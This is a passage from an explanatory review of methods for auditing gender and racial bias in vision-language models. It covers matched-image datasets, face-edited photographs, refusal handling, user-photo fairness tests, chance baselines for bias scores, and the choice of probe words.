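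Even the colour of a garment can affect a model's gender associations. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of workers whose faces and gender were not visible. They measured whether a model's internal representation of each picture was closer to words for men or words for women. A pink hat roughly halved the male association of a construction worker, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female association of a nurse, compared with blue ones. Two photographs of nurses in different-coloured scrubs are therefore not well matched.

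The same study shows that models' answers depend heavily on the form of the question. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked for a description of a faceless hairdresser, three of their four models always used gender-neutral wording. When they required a one-word guess, all four models answered "male" for at least 88% of the pictures, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Real photographs of construction workers and nurses produced results similar to those from generated pictures.

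### Generated pictures of matched people

One way to remove confounding is to generate the pictures. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) started from captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" and varied the race and gender. An image generator would normally turn two such captions into unrelated scenes. As it builds a picture, it computes attention maps, which link each word of the caption to areas of the image. Howard and colleagues shared these maps between captions, which kept the layout and changed mainly the person.

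The pictures covered 260 occupations, six races, two genders and five physical characteristics, such as obesity. Automatic filters kept 170,832 of 5.4 million candidate pictures, in 13,824 matched sets. In a sample of sets that varied race and gender, 97.5% of the pictures showed what their captions described. One filter removed sets in which CLIP could not detect the intended race, gender or physical characteristic in enough of the pictures, so the people in the remaining pictures may look more typical of their groups than real people do. Howard and colleagues also used the sets to audit CLIP, which had helped to select them.

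In the 2024 study, Howard and colleagues showed these pictures to chat-type models and collected 57 million responses to prompts such as a request for five keywords about the person. For each matched set, they subtracted the lowest toxicity score from the highest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among five open models, the average difference across race and gender was between 0.05 and 0.20, depending on the model and prompt. Random variation between responses would produce some difference even in an unbiased model, but it would not consistently give one group the highest scores. Among the most extreme cases, 40% to 50% of the most toxic responses were about Black people, who appear in only one picture in six.

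PAIRS is much smaller, with 200 pictures. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, made them with the image generator Midjourney and checked each one by eye. The pictures show 50 scenes, each in four versions, with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. In 20 scenes, the person could have either of two jobs, one mostly done by men and one mostly done by women, such as a doctor or a nurse in hospital scrubs. Another 20 show everyday life, and 10 could suggest a crime, such as a person opening a window who might be a burglar or the homeowner.

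Fraser and Kiritchenko scored each answer about jobs 1 if it chose the mostly male job, −1 if it chose the mostly female one and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores for men and for women. All four models they tested chose the mostly male job significantly more often for men than for women. On social status, three of the four favoured white people, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

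The models' answers to direct questions about crime showed no significant racial difference, but their descriptions and stories did in some scenes. For a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used crime-related words for the Black man, three did so for the white man, and none did for the white woman. In one story, a Black runner "grew up in a low-income neighborhood", while the white runner's parents were successful businesspeople. These findings come from a handful of pictures, which also differ slightly in their backgrounds. Fraser and Kiritchenko reply that it is also a problem if such small differences increase a model's bias.

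### Editing only the face

Fully generated pictures may also contain the generator's own stereotypes, and models may respond to them differently than to real photographs. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems by starting with 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They then used a Google image editor to produce ten versions of each photograph, one for every combination of two genders and five races (white, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). They instructed the editor to change the face and leave the clothes, pose, background, expression and approximate age alone. The resulting 480 pictures form the FOCUS dataset. The researchers used it in a set of three tests, called REFLECT, to audit five models: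 GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2.

The first test shows the model two versions of the same photograph and asks which person appears to have the higher income, which appears better educated, or which the model would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Ten versions make 45 pairs, so the 48 photographs give 2,160 pairs per question. The model sees each pair twice, in both orders, and the comparison counts only if it chooses the same face both times. The win rate of a group g is

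WinRate(g) = comparisons in which the model chose a face from g / comparisons that included a face from g

If Black women appear in 40 comparisons and win 4, their win rate is 0.1. If the model has no preference, each of the ten groups should have a win rate of about 0.5. The baseline is different when the formula as written is used to compare all men with all women. A pair of two men always counts as a win for men, so men would have a win rate of 0.64 even if the model had no preference. Chen and colleagues avoid this in their main gender comparison by using only pairs of a man and a woman of the same race.

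The second test shows one picture and uses VisBias's multiple-choice questions on income and education. Chen and colleagues summarise the answers in two ways. The mean gap compares a group's average answer, μ(g), with that of a reference group:

Δ(g) = (μ(g) − μ(reference)) / μ(reference)

The auditor converts each salary bracket to its midpoint and numbers the education levels from 1 to 4. The reference group is white people for race and women for gender. If a model's answers average $77,000 for men and $70,000 for women, the gap for men is 10%. The top bracket, "over $100,000", has no midpoint, so the auditor has to choose a value for it.

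A mean can hide differences. If a model gives one group only middle incomes and another a mixture of high and low ones, the averages may be equal. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the whole spread of answers. Let p(g) be the shares of each answer for group g, p the shares for all groups together, and m the average of the two:

JSD(g) = ½ KL(p(g), m) + ½ KL(p, m)

KL(p, m) = sum over all answers of (share in p) × ln(share in p / share in m)

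JSD is 0 if a model's answers for a group are distributed the same way as its answers for everyone. If a model answers "bachelor's degree" for half of all pictures and "master's degree" for the other half, but splits its answers 60–40 for one group, that group's JSD is about 0.005. Huang and colleagues multiply JSD by 1,000, which makes this value 5, and Chen and colleagues' figures are evidently on the same scale. JSD has no sign, so it does not show whether a group did better or worse.

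In the third test, the model acts as a hiring manager. It receives a job title, one of the pictures, and a short biography without a name or gendered pronouns, and must recommend a salary in dollars. Each picture appears with 50 biographies, which makes 24,000 cases.

### How results change with the question

In the paired test, the models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as more comfortable to approach. On income, they tended to choose almost every other group over Black women, and they often chose white men. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to choose men, while the results for Llama and Qwen were weaker and more mixed.

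Chen and colleagues measure how strong these preferences are with a score called polarization. They calculate how far the win rate is from 0.5 for each pair of groups, such as Asian men and white women, and average this distance over all 45 pairs. The maximum score is 0.5. The table also gives, in brackets, the share of pairs in which one group won more than 90% of the time.

| Model | Income | Education | Comfort in approaching |
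|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.434 (79%) | 0.423 (74%) | 0.176 (3%) |
| GPT-5 | 0.418 (71%) | 0.393 (68%) | 0.221 (7%) |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.391 (63%) | 0.180 (1%) | 0.260 (21%) |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.380 (59%) | 0.246 (16%) | 0.290 (28%) |

Gemini's polarization of 0.434 on income means that the favoured group in a typical pairing won about 93% of the time. With at most 48 comparisons per pairing, chance would produce a polarization of about 0.06. This is a very strong preference between pictures that differ mainly in the face.

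The prompt instructs the model to approximate how people in society might judge others, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes". A model that only reports stereotypes as instructed would also score high, so the paired test cannot show that a model would apply them in its own decisions.

The other two tests do not prompt models for stereotypes, and their results are less uniform. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-5, Gemini, Qwen and Llama put men in higher salary brackets than women, and most non-white groups in lower brackets than white people. On education, GPT-5 gave women higher levels than men, although it tended to choose men in the paired test on the same pictures. DeepSeek's JSD was low because it chose nearly the same answer for every picture, which is weak evidence of how it would treat people in other tasks.

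Many of these multiple-choice gaps could depend on which photographs Chen and colleagues chose. When they repeatedly resampled the photographs, the 95% interval for the mean gap excluded zero for race in four of eight combinations of model and question, and for gender in only one. For JSD, the interval excluded zero in all eight, but this is weak evidence because JSD cannot be negative and is almost always above zero in a sample.

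In the salary test, the direction of the gaps depended on the model and the occupation. The gaps were largest for CEOs, with some models recommending much lower salaries for non-white candidates. In other occupations, the racial gaps were smaller or reversed. The table gives p-values for race, which are the probabilities of differences at least this large if race had no effect.

| Occupation | Llama 3.2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
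|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.019 | 0.133 | 0.478 |
| Cook | below 0.001 | 0.474 | below 0.001 |
| Doctor | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.942 |
| Lawyer | below 0.001 | 0.867 | 0.808 |
| Nurse | 0.003 | 0.167 | 0.008 |
| Teacher | below 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.020 |
| All six | below 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.470 |

Only Llama showed a racial effect in every occupation. For GPT-5, one of the 18 tests by occupation (for race, gender and the two combined) had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. No model showed a significant gender effect when all six occupations were tested together, although effects in opposite directions can cancel out in such a test.

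Even Llama's results may look more certain than they are. The tests treat the 400 combinations of photograph and biography in each occupation as independent, but they use only eight photographs. If the editor happened to make one Black CEO look older, for example, that would affect the recommendations for 50 biographies.

### Does matching reduce the measured bias?

Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's multiple-choice answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias's web photographs. The table gives the JSD values, multiplied by 1,000.

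| Group | Salary, VisBias | Salary, FOCUS | Education, VisBias | Education, FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For salary, every group's value is lower on the matched pictures in FOCUS. Chen and colleagues conclude that the context in real photographs can amplify or reshape differences between groups. For education, however, the values for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people are higher on FOCUS, with the value for Black people roughly doubling from 2.5 to 4.9.

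That reversal could be due to chance, because the values are small. Even if race had no effect and each answer were an independent draw, questions with four answer options would produce average values of up to about 2 with VisBias's 140 pictures per race and up to about 3 with FOCUS's 96. Matching should reduce this noise in FOCUS, but by an unknown amount. The drops in the salary values for Black and Middle Eastern people are too large to be explained by chance.

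Even those drops may not be due to matching alone. VisBias has 700 pictures of many different people, while FOCUS has 480 versions of 48 photographs. VisBias also includes basketball players and firefighters, and FOCUS replaces them with teachers. A few highly paid athletes could raise the salary divergence for their groups whatever the background. A cleaner test would edit only the faces in VisBias's own photographs and compare the answers before and after.

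### What the editor changes besides race and gender

Face editing cannot change only the intended attribute. It may also alter a person's apparent age, expression or hair, and it can put a woman's face on a man's body. Chen and colleagues checked for several of these problems.

The changes to the pictures were mostly confined to the face area, as intended, with an average difference of 0.141 inside it and 0.022 outside. GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a sample. In 12.1% of the versions, the expression differed from the usual one for that photograph. Leaving out those versions barely changed the results on whom the models would approach, and the win rates with and without them had a rank correlation of 0.94.

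The gender gap in salary answers was larger when the edited face did not match the gender of the original person (0.148) than when it did (0.112). Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the mismatch between face and body, but most of the gap remains when they match.

Other checks are less reassuring. Flipping the pictures left to right changed 18% of the salary answers, although it did not significantly change the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues also remade 120 pictures with OpenAI's image editor. For Gemini's salary answers, the gender gap had the same direction with both editors in only half of the occupations. They describe the differences in JSD between editors as small, at 0.074 or less, but the largest JSD in their main results is only about 0.018 before multiplication by 1,000. With two photographs per occupation, such differences may be mostly noise, so this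 check can neither confirm nor rule out an effect of the editor.

### Can clothing be separated from race or religion?

Comparing matched photographs assumes that race and gender can change while the rest of the picture stays the same. Howard and colleagues acknowledge critics of such tests, including the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart. The critics doubt that race can be changed separately, like the colour of a shirt, since it also depends on how people live and how others treat them. In VisBias, "hijab" was among the words that distinguished descriptions of Middle Eastern people. FOCUS keeps the clothes from the original photograph, so it cannot test how wearing a hijab affects a model's response to a woman.

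*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead lets clothes and backgrounds vary. The researchers argue that strict control would make pictures less realistic because, for example, many Sikh men wear turbans. They generated pictures of people with about 150 identities, including nationalities, religions and disabilities, doing 75 activities such as cooking and programming. They then placed two people side by side and asked three models who was struggling, who was better at the activity and whom to choose for a related job. The benchmark's more than 30 million pictures are combinations of about 24,000 individual ones, roughly one per gender for each identity and activity. An oddity in one picture therefore recurs in every pair that includes it.

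The models often chose Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern people as the ones who were struggling, but they also chose Asian people for jobs more often than white people. An audit that asked only one of these questions would have reached a different conclusion about which group the models favoured.

Because the pictures are not matched, some of these preferences may be due to differences in background or clothing, such as a kitchen or a coat. Raj and colleagues repeated the job questions with real photographs of people cooking and programming, and for most groups the results were close to those from generated pictures. This makes it less likely that the image generator caused the preferences, but clothes and backgrounds also vary in the real photographs.

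## The case for testing how a model treats its user

Chat-type models often give no usable answer when asked to guess a stranger's job or character from a photograph. Hirota and colleagues took 300 random prompts from each of four bias benchmarks, gave them to several models and checked the answers by hand. All four benchmarks require judgments about the people pictured. SBBench, for instance, contains images of several people with questions such as which of them is more intelligent. PAIRS is the set of matched scenes described above. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

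| Model | SBBench | ModScan | VLA-gender | PAIRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 98 | 98 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 49 | 97 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90 | 94 | 90 | 35 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 80 | 63 | 71 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80 | 61 | 86 | 41 |

The problem also affects models that anyone can download. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, refused more often than GPT-5 on two of the four benchmarks. However, Hirota and colleagues counted as a refusal any answer that they could not use to compare groups, including "Unsure", which is often the correct answer to a question about a stranger's intelligence.

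Refusals also depend on the form of the question. In VisBias, GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 refused at least 98.8% of the multiple-choice questions about one person, but all three answered when asked to compare two people's income or education.

### Three ways to count a refusal

Suppose an auditor shows a model 100 matched pairs of a man and a woman and asks who earns more in each pair. The model refuses 80 times, picks the man 16 times and picks the woman 4 times. The bias score is the number of choices for men minus the number for women, divided by the number of pairs.

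| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as unbiased | (16 − 4) / 100 | 0.12 |
| Discard them | (16 − 4) / 20 | 0.60 |
| Treat the test as failed | (16 − 84) / 100 to (96 − 4) / 100 | anywhere from −0.68 to 0.92 |

Huang and colleagues count refusals as unbiased. This makes sense if the auditor wants to know what users will see, since a model that refuses to compare two people treats both alike. But it also gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, whatever associations it has learned.

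Chen and colleagues discard refusals in REFLECT's paired test. Of the 19.2% of comparisons they lost, 87.3% were refusals and the rest were inconsistent choices. Discarding refusals assumes that the model would have answered those questions much as it answered the others. The share of comparisons kept was the same for men and women, but it differed between races by about 3.7% overall and by about 11% on the question of whom the model would feel comfortable approaching. The results on that question therefore depend most on this assumption.

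Hirota and colleagues treat a high refusal rate as a failed measurement. In the last row of the table, for example, 80 answers are missing, so the true preference could be strong in either direction. This is the most cautious treatment, but it leaves the auditor without a result.

None of the three treatments checks whether the model refuses one group more than another. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a gap in a text-only test of three small models. Its prompts asked how the models would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a history of mental illness. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the prompts instead asked what help to give, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

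Kashif and colleagues ran the refusals through seven automatic bias detectors, and none identified the gap. One detector, which looks for biased words, had rated the answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. Adding the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains no biased words. A second word list, HurtLex, appeared to detect the gap, but only because it contains the word "can", which the software had split off from "can't". Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers. This would also be useful in image audits, although a gap in one small text model is little evidence of how common such gaps are.

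### Attaching a photo of the user

Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by presenting a FairFace photograph as a picture of the user and asking for something unrelated to it. They repeat this with faces from each demographic group and compare the outputs. When they test for gender, they keep the mix of races and ages the same for men and women, and they balance the groups similarly when they test for race. None of the models in the table above refused any of these requests.

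Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, had already tested ChatGPT in a similar way, using names instead of photographs. They used the term "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the person using a chatbot, as opposed to someone the system is asked to judge. They argued that it should be tested separately because people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

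Hirota and colleagues used three tasks:

- **Story generation.** The model writes a short story about an imaginary person and must state the character's job, education, field of study, family situation and personality, among other details. There are 500 photographs per group and one story per photograph. A language model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the details.
- **Term explanation.** The model explains 120 college-level terms, such as "eigenvalue" and "fugue", to users in 100 photographs per group. Qwen3-32B picks the most technical explanation from a set with one explanation per group.
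- **Exam questions.** The model answers 100 multiple-choice questions in each of six college subjects, and the auditor compares its accuracy across groups.

The bias score for all three is the total variation distance (TVD), which measures how far a set of shares is from an even split. With n groups whose shares are p₁ to pₙ:

TVD = ½ (|p₁ − 1/n| + |p₂ − 1/n| + … + |pₙ − 1/n|)

Hirota and colleagues divide this by its maximum, 1 − 1/n, and multiply by 100, so that 0 means an even split and 100 means all cases fall in one group. Suppose 30 stories have a nurse as the main character, 24 written for women and 6 for men. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the TVD is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, and the score is 100 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 60. They average these scores over all jobs, do the same for the other details, and average the results.

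In the exam task, the shares come from each group's accuracy. If a model gets 90% of questions right for women and 88% for men, the score is about 1.1. A score of 10 therefore means something quite different in the exam task than in the story task.

### Results for 20 models

The table gives scores for seven of the 20 models.

| Model | Gender: stories | Gender: terms | Gender: exam | Race: stories | Race: terms | Race: exam |
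|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.53 | 3.59 | 0.50 | 16.80 | 4.61 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.33 | 4.91 | 1.10 | 19.50 | 4.91 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 26.29 | 6.88 | 1.47 | 21.19 | 3.90 | 0.99 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.41 | 3.20 | 2.64 | 21.88 | 4.51 | 2.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.64 | 11.64 | 1.43 | 23.70 | 5.87 | 1.20 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.57 | 14.41 | 1.63 | 24.52 | 6.37 | 0.92 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.03 | 2.85 | 1.36 | 26.49 | 4.26 | 0.93 |

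In the stories, characters were more often mechanics for male users and nurses for female users. Health workers appeared more often for Black users, and lawyers for white users. The four commercial models averaged 18.99 on stories, against 29.29 for the 16 open ones, though GPT-4o had a higher gender score than LLaVA-OneVision or the larger Gemma model. Hirota and colleagues suggest that commercial developers reduce bias by monitoring and updating their models after release, but they had no data to test this.

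Models' scores on one task were at most weakly correlated with their scores on another (−0.11 to 0.21). InternVL3.5-14B, for example, had the highest gender score of all 20 models on stories but one of the lower ones on explanations.

Hirota and colleagues also conclude that bias grows as tasks become more open-ended, because the average score was 27.23 for stories, 4.67 for explanations and 1.48 for exam questions. The scores do not support this, since the tasks put different quantities into the formula and have different chance levels.

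### What chance alone would give

Like JSD, TVD cannot be negative, so random differences between groups always push it up. If a job appears in only one story, that story belongs to one group, so the job scores 100 even if the model ignored the photograph. Hirota and colleagues give no chance baseline and mention no minimum number of stories per job. The table shows the average score, calculated from the formula, that a job would get from an unbiased model.

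| Stories in which the job appears | Chance score, two genders | Chance score, seven races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 86 |
| 10 | 25 | 37 |
| 25 | 16 | 23 |
| 100 | 8 | 11 |

The racial scores for stories all lie between 16.80 and 27.84. An unbiased model would score in this range if each job, field of study or personality trait appeared in roughly 17 to 45 stories, which is plausible for a test with 3,500 stories and many possible jobs. Chance could therefore account for much or even nearly all of the racial score. GPT-5's racial scores fit this explanation, at 25.05 for jobs, which can take many values, and 4.74 for family situation, which has only three. But stereotypes about jobs could produce the same pattern, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the published averages.

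The evidence on gender is stronger. Gender scores ranged from 14.33 to 48.03, and some are too high relative to the same model's racial score to be due to chance alone. The race test has more groups, which raises the score expected by chance, and 3.5 times as many stories, which lowers it. Given both effects, an unbiased model's racial score should be at least about two thirds of its gender score. InternVL3.5-14B's racial score was only 55% of its gender score, so at least part of the gender score must reflect a real difference. GPT-5 scored higher on race than on gender, so this comparison cannot show whether its score of 14.53 is "clear bias", as Hirota and colleagues call it.

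They could settle the matter with their existing data by shuffling the group labels among the stories and recalculating the score many times, which would give each model's chance level. WEAT testers reshuffle their words in much the same way. Eloundou and colleagues instead accounted for chance by counting the pairs of responses that fit a harmful stereotype, such as advising John to be a doctor and Mary a nurse, and subtracting the pairs that reversed it. Random variation produces both kinds equally often, so it cancels out. By this measure, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs across ordinary English prompts. Rates were highest for story writing, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged more than 2%.

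The explanation scores have another problem. Hirota and colleagues say they calculated a score for each term and then averaged the scores. With 100 comparisons per term, chance alone would give a gender score of about 8, but 16 of the 20 models scored below 5. The researchers probably pooled all the comparisons in a subject first, which would lower the chance level to about 2. Many models' gender scores are only slightly above that, at 2.3 to 3.8.

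Their most striking examples do not match these averages either. They report that male users received the more technical explanation up to 90% of the time in computer science. A rate of 90% would give a score of 80, but no model scored above 17.54 in that subject. The examples may come from individual terms.

### Can a language model judge the outputs?

The scores for stories and explanations also depend on Qwen3-32B's judgments. Human evaluators agreed with it in 97 of 100 cases, but every case compared one explanation for a man with one for a woman. For race, Qwen3-32B chose the most technical of seven explanations, which is harder, and Hirota and colleagues did not compare those choices with human ones. They did test two other language models in place of Qwen3-32B for extracting details from the stories. The resulting scores correlated with the originals at 0.96 to 0.99, which shows that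 the three models produce similar results.

Eloundou and colleagues asked a language model whether pairs of responses reinforced harmful stereotypes and compared its ratings with those of a diverse group of people. The model's ratings matched theirs closely on gender but less well on race. The same weakness may not affect Hirota and colleagues' results, because picking out technical language is simpler than recognizing a stereotype.

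### Is adapting to a user always bias?

A teacher can explain things differently to different students without being unfair. Eloundou and colleagues saw reasons both for and against a chatbot adapting to the demographic associations of a user's name. The chatbot cannot reliably infer anyone's gender or race from a name, but in some contexts adapting might give users more of what they want.

Hirota and colleagues reply that a face reveals nothing about what a person knows or likes. A model that gives a man a more technical explanation must be inferring his knowledge from his gender, which they regard as stereotyping. They allow a model to match a character's gender or race to the user's and leave those details out of the score.

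This reply is persuasive for explanations, but their treatment of age complicates it. They left age out of the audit because it is reasonable to simplify an explanation for a child, so they accept that appearance can sometimes justify a different answer. A child's face is some evidence of what explanation the child needs, and a woman's face might be weak evidence of the same thing, so the objection to simplifying for women has to be that it is unfair to individuals. The request also asks for an explanation "so that I can understand it", which invites the model to adapt to the user when its only information about them is the photograph.

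For stories, leaving out the character's gender does not remove its influence. Suppose a model gives female users female characters, which Hirota and colleagues permit, and tends to make any female character a nurse. Female users will then get more stories about nurses even if the user's gender has no direct effect on the character's job. The model does stereotype women, but it would do the same for a man who asked for a story about a woman. Every story has to state its character's gender, so an auditor could separate the two effects by comparing only stories whose characters have the same gender.

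### What developers report about their own models

The newest commercial model in this audit is GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced. Developers publish safety test results for new models in system cards. The vision sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report how often each model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Neither section compares the model's answers by the gender or race of the person in a picture. A model could get a perfect score on these tests and still write about nurses when shown women and mechanics when shown men.

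Hirota and colleagues predict that refusals will make older benchmarks less and less usable. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model is less likely than earlier ones to refuse harmless requests. That result covers harmless requests in general, so Astra may still refuse to guess a stranger's income.

Eloundou and colleagues' study of names, conducted at OpenAI, shows how much a developer can test. They examined six models on 66 common tasks, using millions of real conversations. They also compared models before and after the final stages of training and found that those stages reduced measured bias by a factor of about 3 to 12. Outside auditors cannot repeat the study exactly because the conversations are private, but Eloundou and colleagues published how OpenAI's models receive a user's name and profile so that others can run similar tests.

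## Which words and categories to use as probes

An audit can find bias only on the subjects the auditor chose to test. This choice is explicit in a word association test, where the auditor lists the probe words, but the other approaches involve it too. For example, VisBias's multiple-choice questions cover income, education, politics and religion, so they cannot reveal whether a model links a group with crime.

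Researchers who study bias in text call probe words "seeds". Antoniak and Mimno argued that seed lists can carry biases of their own, and that auditors should check the reasoning behind a list before using it. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) is a reproduction study that revisits this claim. So-B-IT's list is a good candidate for such a check because it is long and the paper prints it.

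### How So-B-IT's authors built the list

Hamidieh and colleagues first chose nine categories. They took four (criminal justice, education and wealth, healthcare, and occupation) from a 2020 study of how US federal agencies use AI, choosing areas where pictures of faces could be used to harm marginalised groups. The other five are subjects that a model might use as a proxy for race or gender.

They then collected words from earlier research on language models and image captioning, and hand-picked the ones they thought could lead to harmful associations. They asked GPT-3.5 for more candidates and kept about 40% of its suggestions. They give no fixed rule for keeping or dropping a word, so another team following the same steps would get a different list. They acknowledge that their choices lean towards a Western view.

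The table shows the published list, with the number of entries counted from the paper's appendix.

| Category | Entries | Sample words | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 166 | doctor, geologist, maid | People stereotype doctors as men and nurses as women; less-studied jobs may show new biases |
| Behaviour | 77 | bossy, calm, submissive | Wrong assumptions about behaviour often harm minorities |
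| Criminal justice | 28 | felon, thug, hacker | Courts and police use risk scores, some with more false alarms for Black inmates |
| Appearance | 25 | beautiful, chubby, tall | Beauty standards affect self-worth, especially in minority groups |
| Religion | 25 | hindu, muslim, superstitious | Religious discrimination is common at work and in courts |
| Politics | 24 | liberal, fascist, populist | Models may link power or political beliefs to particular groups |
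| Education and wealth | 23 | illiterate, elite, homeless | Employers discriminate by education, and universities predict who will drop out |
| Portrayal in media | 23 | exotic, tribal, third-world | News and social media repeat stereotypes about regions |
| Healthcare | 14 | disabled, obese, uninsured | Bias worsens care for older people, minorities and people with mental illness |

These add up to 405 entries, or 400 different words, although the paper gives the total as 374. The number of categories is ten in the abstract but nine in the main text and appendix. The tenth, "Stereotyping", appears only in a table of results, with words such as "redneck" and "geek". At least ten words with reported results, including "oriental", "migrant" and "princess", are missing from the published list. Hamidieh and colleagues must therefore have tested a somewhat different list, so other researchers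 cannot reproduce the category scores exactly from the published one.

### How individual words could shift a category's score

The effects below come from analyzing the published list, and Hamidieh and colleagues do not report them. A category's score is the average normalized entropy of its words, so a word that retrieves a lopsided set of faces lowers the score, whatever the reason for the imbalance.

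Five words appear in two categories each: "aggressive" (behaviour and crime), "lazy" (behaviour and education), "savage" (crime and media), "primitive" (media and religion) and "radical" (politics and religion). If the caption is the same, each word retrieves the same 100 faces in both categories, which makes the categories look slightly more alike. For example, if "radical" had an entropy of 0.4 and the other 24 religion words averaged 0.8, the religion score would still be 0.784. It is harder to say what such a word measures, because a word like "savage" can mean violent or uncivilised and the caption does not specify which.

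At least five occupation words, including "actress", "policeman" and "delivery man", specify a gender, so even correct retrieval gives them an entropy of 0. If the other 161 occupations averaged 0.80, these five would lower the category's score to about 0.78. That drop counts the words' correct meanings as bias, but it is too small to explain a wide gap between occupation and the other categories. Gendered words have far more effect on lists of the most extreme associations. In OpenCLIP, the occupation word closest to men was "delivery man" and the one closest to women was "princess", but neither is evidence of a stereotype.

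The religion category has a more serious problem because it mixes names of faiths with judgments. Eleven of its 25 entries name a faith or a position on faith, such as "buddhist" or "atheist". Another eight are mostly hostile judgments, such as "fanatical" and "superstitious", and the rest include "spiritual" and "seeker". If one model averaged 0.6 on the eleven names and 0.9 on the other fourteen words, and a second model did the reverse, their category scores would be 0.77 and 0.73. The first model would mainly have learned which faiths are common among which peoples, while the second would link words like "fanatical" to particular races. Separate scores for names and judgments would show this difference, but the category average hardly does.

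A few entries may not describe a person. "A photo of a printer" suggests a machine, and "a photo of a drawer" suggests furniture. The race and gender of the faces retrieved for these captions are weak evidence of how the model represents people in those jobs. Hamidieh and colleagues' measure of how well a caption fits faces in general could help identify such words.

### Short lists for particular questions

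Agarwal and colleagues chose their crime and non-human labels because applying them to a person is among the most degrading mistakes a model could make. They also tested CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress with two much longer lists, the first of which contained 300 occupations. When they counted every label with a probability above 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. When they raised the threshold to 4%, the most probable labels for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator".

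The second list combined the labels that image services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had given to the same photographs. Given this list, CLIP attached labels about hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. A list of occupations could not have revealed the difference in appearance labels, because it had no words for appearance.

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) object that earlier auditors picked their words ad hoc, and take their own from social psychology, which has studied for decades which traits people use to predict a stranger's intentions and character. One theory, the stereotype content model, has two dimensions, warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can carry out their plans). A later theory, the ABC model, has three, agency (social and economic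 success), beliefs (progressive or conservative) and communion (similar to warmth). The table gives the words for the ABC model.

| Dimension | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | powerful, high-status, dominating, wealthy, confident, competitive | powerless, low-status, dominated, poor, meek, passive |
| Beliefs | science-oriented, alternative, liberal, modern | religious, conventional, conservative, traditional |
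| Communion | trustworthy, sincere, friendly, benevolent, likable, altruistic | untrustworthy, dishonest, unfriendly, threatening, unpleasant, egoistic |

Psychologists validated these words on people, but CLIP does not organise them the same way. Hausladen and colleagues compared the words' text embeddings and found that opposites such as "powerful" and "powerless" were not significantly further apart than words on the same side, such as "powerful" and "wealthy". They then varied one feature at a time in computer-generated faces. When they changed the lighting, the faces' similarities to opposite sets of words rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. When they changed a frown to a smile, the similarities to the two sets of agency words moved in opposite directions (−0.99), but the similarities to the two sets of belief words still moved together (0.90).

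A group that matches "friendly" well may also match "unfriendly" well. An auditor who uses such opposites has to compare the group's scores for both words, but So-B-IT scores each word separately.

### Words for other groups and for kinds of work

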